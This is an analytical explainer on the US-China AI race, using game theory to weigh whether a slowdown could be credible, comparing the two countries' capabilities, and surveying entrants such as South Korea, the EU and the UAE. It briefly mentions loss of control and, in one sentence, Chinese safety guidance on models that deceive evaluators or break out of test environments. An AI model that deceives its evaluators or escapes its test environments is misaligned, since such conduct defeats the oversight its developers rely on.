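# Great-power AI races, new regional competitors and the credibility of a slowdown

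## What is an AI race, and what would make a slowdown credible?

An AI race is a competition in which each side develops artificial intelligence faster than it would otherwise choose, or accepts risks it would otherwise refuse, because it fears that the other will get there first. Between states, the term nearly always refers to the United States and China. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes them as the two countries building the world's most advanced AI systems, and as rivals that each see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI because it is profitable, and would spend about as much if the other did not exist, are not in a race. Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are in a race by this definition.

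The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, and the work of extending them. That work requires compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. A side's lead is how far ahead it is, usually measured in months of development.

### What the two sides hope to win

The most modest prize is economic. A country that uses highly capable AI before its rivals do could grow faster than they can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. An economic race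 also has no clear finish line. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a state's advantage might come from spreading general-purpose AI through its economy rather than from developing it first, in which case a lead of a few months would matter little.

The military stakes are larger and harder to judge. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could leave an adversary unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts. Rendall and colleagues, who report both views, add that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

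The strongest claims concern artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that it would give its owners a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman explain that for this to be true, military capability would have to jump very quickly and the new system would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. If the gains were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up. If either condition fails, a country can survive coming second and has much less reason to hurry.

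Both sides would suffer from a loss of control over the same technology, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They observe that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it. They add that, in theory, control is hardest to keep during the kind of rapid jump in capability that would make the system decisive. The kind of contest a government is in depends largely on how heavily it weighs this shared danger against the prize.

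### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the two tables below, the American and Chinese governments can each either hold back or race. Each box shows the American ranking first and the Chinese ranking second, with 4 for the outcome a side likes best and 1 for the outcome it likes least.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
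| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (a payoff of 4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side would want to break its promise even if it fully believed the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) identifies this as the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence: racing remains each state's best choice even when both accept that it could end in catastrophe.

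Trust dilemma, or stag hunt:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each side now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the rest get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to arms policy, where mutual disarmament corresponds to catching the stag and disarming alone corresponds to getting nothing.

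In this game, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If we treat the rankings as quantities and q is the probability the United States assigns to China holding back, then holding back is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) to the United States and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better when q exceeds one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 90%. Two governments can therefore both prefer restraint, know that they prefer it, and still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

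The difference matters because the two games have different remedies. Reliable information about the other side's conduct may be enough to resolve a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement also has to change the payoffs, for instance by making it less attractive to race alone. Repetition can help too, and Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt if the players expect to repeat it indefinitely.

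Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and conclude from it that racing raises the risks of war, loss of control, and extreme concentration of power inside the winning state. This argument has force with people who accept the premise and take those dangers seriously. But an official who thinks that the developers will keep control and that the rival will not dare to attack would still most prefer to race while the rival holds back, and so is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues find that either dilemma can arise in their model, depending largely on how bad states believe a loss of control would be. They also credit Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* with connecting the two views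 in a single model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding shared catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

Officials may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who argues for an AI race by comparing only an American victory with a Chinese one also leaves out the possibility that neither side races.

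### Why rivals who want restraint may still not get it

In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. Similarly, one government may build a large AI programme to avoid falling behind, and its rival may see it as a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

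The severity of the dilemma depends mainly on how badly a state would be hurt if it held back and its rival did not. Jervis argues that a state that can withstand some cheating can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. He gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. Current debates about whether the United States can safely slow down AI development are often about the size of a similar margin.

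A commitment problem can arise even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the term for situations in which a deal would benefit everyone but at least one party would have an incentive to break it. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction doesn't solve the problem, because a gunslinger killed in an ambush cannot retaliate later.

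Fearon also works out when such a deal can hold without a sheriff. Let p<sub>f</sub> be a state's chance of winning a war if it strikes first and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if it strikes second, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting, measured as shares of what is in dispute. A self-enforcing peace exists only if

p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> < c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

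Suppose that each side would lose 0.15 by fighting a war, or 0.3 together. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the gain is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so a deal can hold. If it raises the chance from 20% to 80%, the gain is 0.6 and no deal enforces itself, although both sides would still be better off with one. Fearon is writing about war, but the same reasoning applies to AI if a secret return to development takes the place of the surprise attack. The larger the head start from cheating, relative to the losses from falling back into a race, the fewer agreements can survive. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal, and thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range of workable ones.

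Scholars disagree somewhat about how much fear can damage cooperation when neither side has a real incentive to cheat. Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a reciprocal fear of surprise attack could stop even players in a stag hunt from cooperating. Robert Powell later argued that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. On that view, the rewards of cheating threaten a US-China agreement more than misunderstanding does.

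Shifts in power make the problem worse, because a state that expects to be much stronger later cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that a country with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could abandon any treaty it had signed beforehand, because no one would be able to punish it.

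### Slowdowns, pauses and dialogues

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development. In a unilateral slowdown, one side slows down whatever its rival does. This requires no treaty or inspectors, but that side gives up some of its lead. Aschenbrenner favours racing, but he recommends a large American lead partly so that the United States can "cash in" some of it for safety work at the critical moment. The standard objection, which Roussel and colleagues quote from the American Enterprise Institute, is that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, made a similar argument about competitors as calls for a slowdown grew in September 2026.

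In a mutual slowdown, each side slows down only if the other does too. This protects the lead but requires each side to know what the other is doing.

A pause is a slowdown in which work to raise frontier capability stops for a time. It can be unilateral or mutual, and it can end on a set date or when a condition is met. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In an October 2025 statement, it called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

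Dialogue alone does not slow an AI race. Sheehan sees the governmental channel that the United States and China agreed to establish after the May 2026 summit in Beijing as a place to exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities and to learn how seriously the other side takes the risks. He thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and he does not want the talks to depend on trust. He warns that without information, leaders on each side will assume that the other is sacrificing safety in a reckless race. In a trust dilemma, that belief is what makes racing the sensible response, so talks could still matter by giving each side better information. Knowing more about the other side would not change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma.

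### Three tests of credibility

A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, so that others can rely on it. Signing in good faith is not enough. The credibility of an AI slowdown depends on whether the parties prefer it to racing, whether they can detect violations, and whether it can withstand competition from outsiders.

For a slowdown to be credible, each party must prefer it to racing and keep preferring it. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, because minds change, new people come to power, and new opportunities arise. A government that signs while it is behind may think differently once it has caught up. Parties that share a danger may also still prefer to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control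 if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

The parties must also be able to catch cheating in time to respond. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, makes the ability to tell cooperation from defection a condition of reciprocity, since a state must recognise what the other side has done before it can respond in kind. Verification means the checks that let states tell the two apart. Satellites can detect a data centre, but it is far harder to tell from a distance what algorithms are running inside it. The danger is a breakout, in which one side secretly resumes development while the other keeps to the agreement. The response window is the time available to answer a breakout before it yields a decisive advantage. If inspectors need four months to discover a breakout and the honest side needs three more to restart its own work, a response takes seven months, so a six-month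 window is too short.

Finally, outsiders, meaning countries that the slowdown does not bind, must be unable to undo it. If an outsider can reach the frontier while the signatories wait, the signatories will have given up their lead without removing the danger.

A third serious competitor could make a credible slowdown harder to achieve. An entrant, meaning a country or region outside the United States and China that begins to build advanced AI or the compute for it, weakens Washington's and Beijing's preference for mutual restraint, because restraint is worth less to them if someone else may gain the advantage they give up. More competitors also make trust harder. If each country independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, a government facing one rival can be 90% confident that nobody will defect. With two rivals the figure is 81%, and with five it is 59%. Where a single reckless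 project could endanger everyone, the outcome may depend on the least cautious actor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were the first to model competitive pressure on safety formally.

New entrants make violations harder to detect because there are more data centres to watch. Some are in countries that have not accepted inspections, and a signatory might move work there that it had promised to stop at home. An entrant that stays outside the agreement directly tests the agreement's robustness. An entrant could also join, and might have little choice if it depends on the signatories for chips.

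How much any of this matters depends on what entrants can build. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but a research programme is a long way from a frontier model. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that the necessary compute and talent are immensely concentrated. That defence could weaken. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms are likely in the long run to let developers reach superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

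## Are the United States and China really racing, and how close are they?

American officials describe AI as a race with China. Chinese officials rarely talk that way, and several specialists on Chinese policy argue that Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, mutual restraint may be easier to reach than American officials suggest, although a country can refuse a slowdown without being in a race.

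### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the plan's drafters call it imperative that the United States and its allies win. A year earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Both parties use this language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, each called for America to beat China (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

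Officials kept up the theme through 2026. On 13 September, Trump rejected calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow down, arguing that the country had to keep its edge because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins SI" wins, as Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'* reported. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's current name for AI in general, so the slogan does not show that he is aiming for superintelligence in the technical sense. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

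American officials have disagreed about what winning means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a belief in Biden's circle that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. That belief partly explains the chip export controls of October 2022. Several of Trump's advisers reject the premise, and one, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026, defined victory as a world that runs on American instead of Chinese technology.

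Under Sacks's definition, selling chips to China can count as winning, and the administration has allowed some sales. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's second-tier H200 AI chips each. If ten companies had each bought the full allowance, China would have gained 750,000 chips. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026.

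In a true race, each side moves fast because it fears the other. Trump's September refusal to slow down seems to fit, since he gave China as his reason. But The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported that he also repeated his claim there that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and a president who sees no danger in going fast might refuse to slow down even if China had no AI industry. The Biden administration is a clearer case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Axios reporting that Biden's officials had concerns about AI but calculated every move and every risk to keep China from getting there first.

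### What Beijing wants

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. Later plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way has much more to gain from getting its factories and hospitals to use it than from reaching a new capability a few months before anyone else.

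Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, its top leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt to develop AGI would require. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American labs. A focus on adopting AI suits a country with a strong industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors. If Ng is right, China's strategy is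 partly a response to scarcity and could change if chips became plentiful.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. There is good evidence that companies use the threat this way. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024, a California bill would have required safety testing, and its opponents warned that it would let China take the lead.

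But a self-interested warning can still be true, so the companies' motives do not settle what China is doing. The critics' case also rests on fewer independent sources than it first appears. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him in making the same argument. The best independent support comes from China specialists such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings, who also think Beijing has other priorities.

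Some evidence fits this reading less well. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Official thinking about advanced AI may also have changed since 2025. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the risks listed in safety guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee now include models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

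### Which evidence separates the two readings?

Beijing would have reason to invest heavily and support its chipmakers whether it wanted to build superintelligence first or only wanted a modern economy that did not depend on American suppliers. Choices where those two aims conflict are more useful evidence of what it wants.

Whether to buy Nvidia's H200 is one such choice. A government sprinting to the frontier would want every good chip it could get, while one building its own chip industry might turn some down. Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to Chinese firms when the Fudan account appeared in late May, and in November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China building its own chip stack. The Fudan account attributes the lack of deliveries more to Washington's terms. The United States wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass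 through American territory for testing, which heightened Chinese fears of tampering. On either explanation, Beijing was willing to go without compute in the short term for independence. That is evidence against a sprint, but a country preparing for a long race might do the same.

A Chinese sprint would probably involve pooling compute from several companies in one project and keeping the best models secret. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. However, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards closing its most capable models and limiting them to approved users. For years, its companies had usually released open-weight models that anyone could download and run. He links the change to fears that the United States would use the models to attack Chinese networks, so the motive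 may be defensive.

On this evidence, China is competing hard for industrial strength and self-sufficiency but is not racing to build superintelligence. American rhetoric could change that. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference when the Action Plan appeared. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

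### How big is the gap?

Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months" behind. Some figures support each claim. The Fudan account cites several from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and an opinion article published in The Brussels Times after the September 2026 summit adds others on usage and electricity.

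| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score, March 2026 | Best American model 2.7% ahead of best Chinese model | Fudan University |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 American, 30 Chinese | Fudan University |
| Private AI investment | American total about 23 times the Chinese total | Fudan University |
| AI chips shipped within China, 2025 | Chinese designs more than 41% | Fudan University |
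| Ability to make advanced chips, November 2026 | China "probably many years behind" (Bessent) | The Straits Times |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, September 2026 | American models about 30%, down from about 70% a year earlier | The Brussels Times |
| Electricity | China adding generating capacity much faster | The Brussels Times |

The smallest gap in the table comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the leader would win roughly 56% of votes against the runner-up. Many users would barely notice the difference. But everyday questions may be too easy to reveal a gap in the work that worries governments most, such as hacking or long research projects.

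The investment gap is far larger than the Arena gap because it measures spending on AI development rather than the performance of the resulting models. The private investment figures also exclude government money. Followers can spend less because they can copy what leaders have already shown to work. A 2026 White House memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means using one model's answers to help train another. Today's investment also pays for future models, so the large spending gap could widen the performance gap later.

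The claims about chips also describe different things. American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so a 41% market share there does not mean that Chinese chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's. Bessent's "many years" refers to China's ability to build its own advanced chips, but he gave no figures, and as a participant in the AI talks with Beijing he has an interest in sounding confident. Still, a country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models if its companies import chips, rent computing power abroad and use what they have efficiently. A shortage of chips then limits how many large models they can train and how many customers they can serve.

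China's position is stronger in electricity, which data centres need. The Stanford index lists energy infrastructure among the areas where China leads. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. If Chinese chipmakers improve faster than American developers can get power, the compute gap could shrink.

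OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, measures popularity, which depends heavily on price. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much. American labs still dominate the expensive end of the market. Cheap Chinese models can therefore spread worldwide without being the most capable, which is what an adoption strategy would aim for.

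Policymakers usually want the gap in months, but converting a difference in test scores into months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Suppose China's best model is 6 points behind on some test. It is six months behind if the leading models gain 12 points a year, but three months behind if they gain 24. If progress sped up, a steady six-month lag would mean a growing difference in capability. Outsiders can test only the models they can use, so all of these estimates will become less reliable if both countries keep their best models from the public.

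### Why a short lead makes restraint hard

A leader that pauses while its rival continues can lose up to a month of its lead for every month it waits. A three-month pause would use up half of a six-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year lead. Uncertainty about the size of the lead also matters more when the lead is short. If American officials estimate their lead at six months but it is actually three, the same pause could leave them with no lead.

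This is the logic behind Aschenbrenner's advice to build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan only works if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and if the US government wants to use its lead for safety when the time comes. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. Trump says the lead is already large, yet he still refuses to slow down. A longer lead would therefore reduce what the United States gives up by slowing down, but it wouldn't make him more likely to do so.

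The country that is behind will judge a freeze by where it expects to be without one. Suppose China is eight months behind and expects to be only four months behind in two years. An agreement that held both countries in place would leave it four months further behind than it expected to be. If it expected to be twelve months behind, the same agreement would help it. When two governments care only about their relative position and agree on the forecast, a freeze that helps one will hurt the other. If each expects to gain ground, neither will want a freeze. In either case, only a benefit that both value, such as a lower risk of losing control of AI, can make a freeze attractive to both.

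China has reasons to expect to gain ground. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Brussels Times article argues that a slowdown now would limit China just as its energy advantages were becoming clearer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace frontier development. To preserve the American lead, he also proposed blocking chip sales to China and cracking down on distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticising threat narratives and "vicious competition". Zhao reads this as an objection to the framing, not a position on any particular way of slowing down.

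Beijing might prefer a different kind of slowdown, in which the United States stopped at its present level and China could keep working until it caught up. Washington would have the stronger reason to object to that version, because the United States would lose its lead.

Bessent draws the opposite lesson from the gap. In May 2026, he said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. A follower that has given up on catching up may prefer to negotiate, and if so, tighter chip controls would make an agreement more likely. But the weak demand for H200s suggests the controls have also made China more determined to make its own chips, and if it expects those chips to improve, it has a reason to wait.

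## Who are the new regional competitors, and what can they build?

Governments outside the United States and China are also spending heavily on AI, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not automatically bind them. Most of these countries are either training models well behind the leaders or building data centres for foreign companies. South Korea has come closest to the frontier, and it relied on American chips to do so.

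### Four roles an entrant can play

A developer near the frontier trains models that are within a few months of the best American or Chinese ones. No entrant does this yet. A fast follower trains its own models but trails further behind, using methods the leaders have already shown to work. A host provides land, electricity and data centres, while foreign companies decide what to run there. A chokepoint holder controls a step in chip production that few others can perform.

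The chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain are mostly in Europe and East Asia. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's main AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those chips, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print them. American developers could not expand without the Netherlands and Taiwan, though neither has a model near the frontier.

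A country can hold several roles, and the combination affects what it would do during a slowdown. If American companies agreed to stop frontier training, they would presumably stop it in their Abu Dhabi data centres too, but a Korean laboratory training its own model would be free to continue.

### South Korea

South Korea is a fast follower that also controls a chokepoint. In 2025 its government began a contest among five teams, each building a domestic foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt). In August 2026 the government cut the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies despite its strong results on international benchmarks.

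The state's contribution is small. Each remaining team receives about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the whole package is worth 120 billion won (roughly $85 million), according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 1,000 B200s would perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. That is about a third of the roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The teams have other chips as well, and better methods now get more out of each operation, but the grant alone would not support a training run at today's frontier.

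Korean models perform better than those numbers would lead one to expect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Newspim's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* reports that in January 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had 51 points and the best Korean model had 32. By August, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 63, and the best Korean model was Motif 3 with 47. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* adds that only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40.

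| Country or region | Best score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 63 (Claude Opus 5) |
| China | Above South Korea's 47 |
| South Korea | 47 (Motif 3) |
| Europe and Canada | Leading models below all four Korean teams, the lowest of which had about 31 |
| Everyone else | 40 or below |

Between January and August, the gap between South Korea and the leader narrowed from 19 points to 16. But South Korea's best model in August still scored less than the leader had in January, which puts it more than seven months behind if the index's scale did not change. Korean models gained 15 points in those seven months. If the frontier had stopped at 63 in August and they had kept up that pace, they would have reached it seven and a half months later, in about April 2027. It might have taken longer, because they would have had fewer new methods to copy from a leader that had stopped.

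The index is also an average, which can hide weaknesses in particular abilities. SK Telecom's model tied for the top score on one mathematics benchmark, with 97.1%, but that is weak evidence of how it compares with the leaders on harder work. The Korean government gave benchmarks only 40% of the weight in its own evaluation, and Motif lost partly because its model did worse on practical use. Artificial Analysis revised the index in September, so later scores are not comparable with these.

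### The European Union

The European Union has a chokepoint in the Netherlands and a fast follower, Mistral, in France. Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, two months after the comparison above, so Europe's position may have improved since.

The EU's plan for more compute depends on AI gigafactories, which are partly state-funded data centres for training and running advanced models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the plan in February 2025, and bidding for up to seven sites opened in July 2026. The Commission speaks of more than €30 billion in investment. Up to €10 billion would come from EU and national budgets, and the Commission hopes private investors will supply the rest, according to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points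 out that firm commitments total only about €1 billion.

Most of the difference comes from the terms of the call. Up to four projects can each receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Up to three larger ones can each receive €200 million and then €800 million. Funding all seven in full would cost the EU €5 billion, with only €1 billion of that in the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The second phase is supposed to multiply the number of AI chips by 2.5 to 3, so more than half of the planned computing power depends on money the EU has not yet secured.

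The schedule is slipping too. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for one of the two groups of projects has moved to 30 December 2026. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027 and to have the first sites running within 18 months of signing contracts. On that schedule, a site contracted in June 2027 would be running by around December 2028.

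Some likely bidders doubt that there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg, relaying another outlet's interviews with participants, reports that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training and use, but the experts interviewed put actual demand at about 30% training and 70% use. Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The Telia-Nokia alliance proposes to spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This would make it less dependent on any single site, but the layout suits many medium-sized jobs better than one very large training run.

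European gigafactories would also run largely on foreign hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winners obtain chips.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have money and energy, and mostly act as hosts. The largest project, the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the developers planned to bring the first 200 megawatts (MW) online in 2026 and that everything beyond Stargate is still only planned.

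Construction has begun on the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that the first advanced chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). An executive of the data-centre company Khazna said that by August two 100 MW buildings had walls and roofs, and workers were installing equipment inside (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). The executive expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year. In late October, however, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

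In January the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). The article uses the name Stargate for the whole 5 GW campus, so the figure could cover one gigawatt or all five, and it may or may not include the chips.

Electricity is the UAE's main advantage, but a large campus would strain even its grid. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, of which data centres took about 3. Running Stargate's 1 gigawatt (GW) all year would take 8.8 TWh, almost three times as much as all the country's existing data centres use. State-backed companies are building a solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres. The National argues that the UAE's real advantage is that state companies plan power stations,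 transmission lines and much of the demand together, while American developers can wait years for a grid connection.

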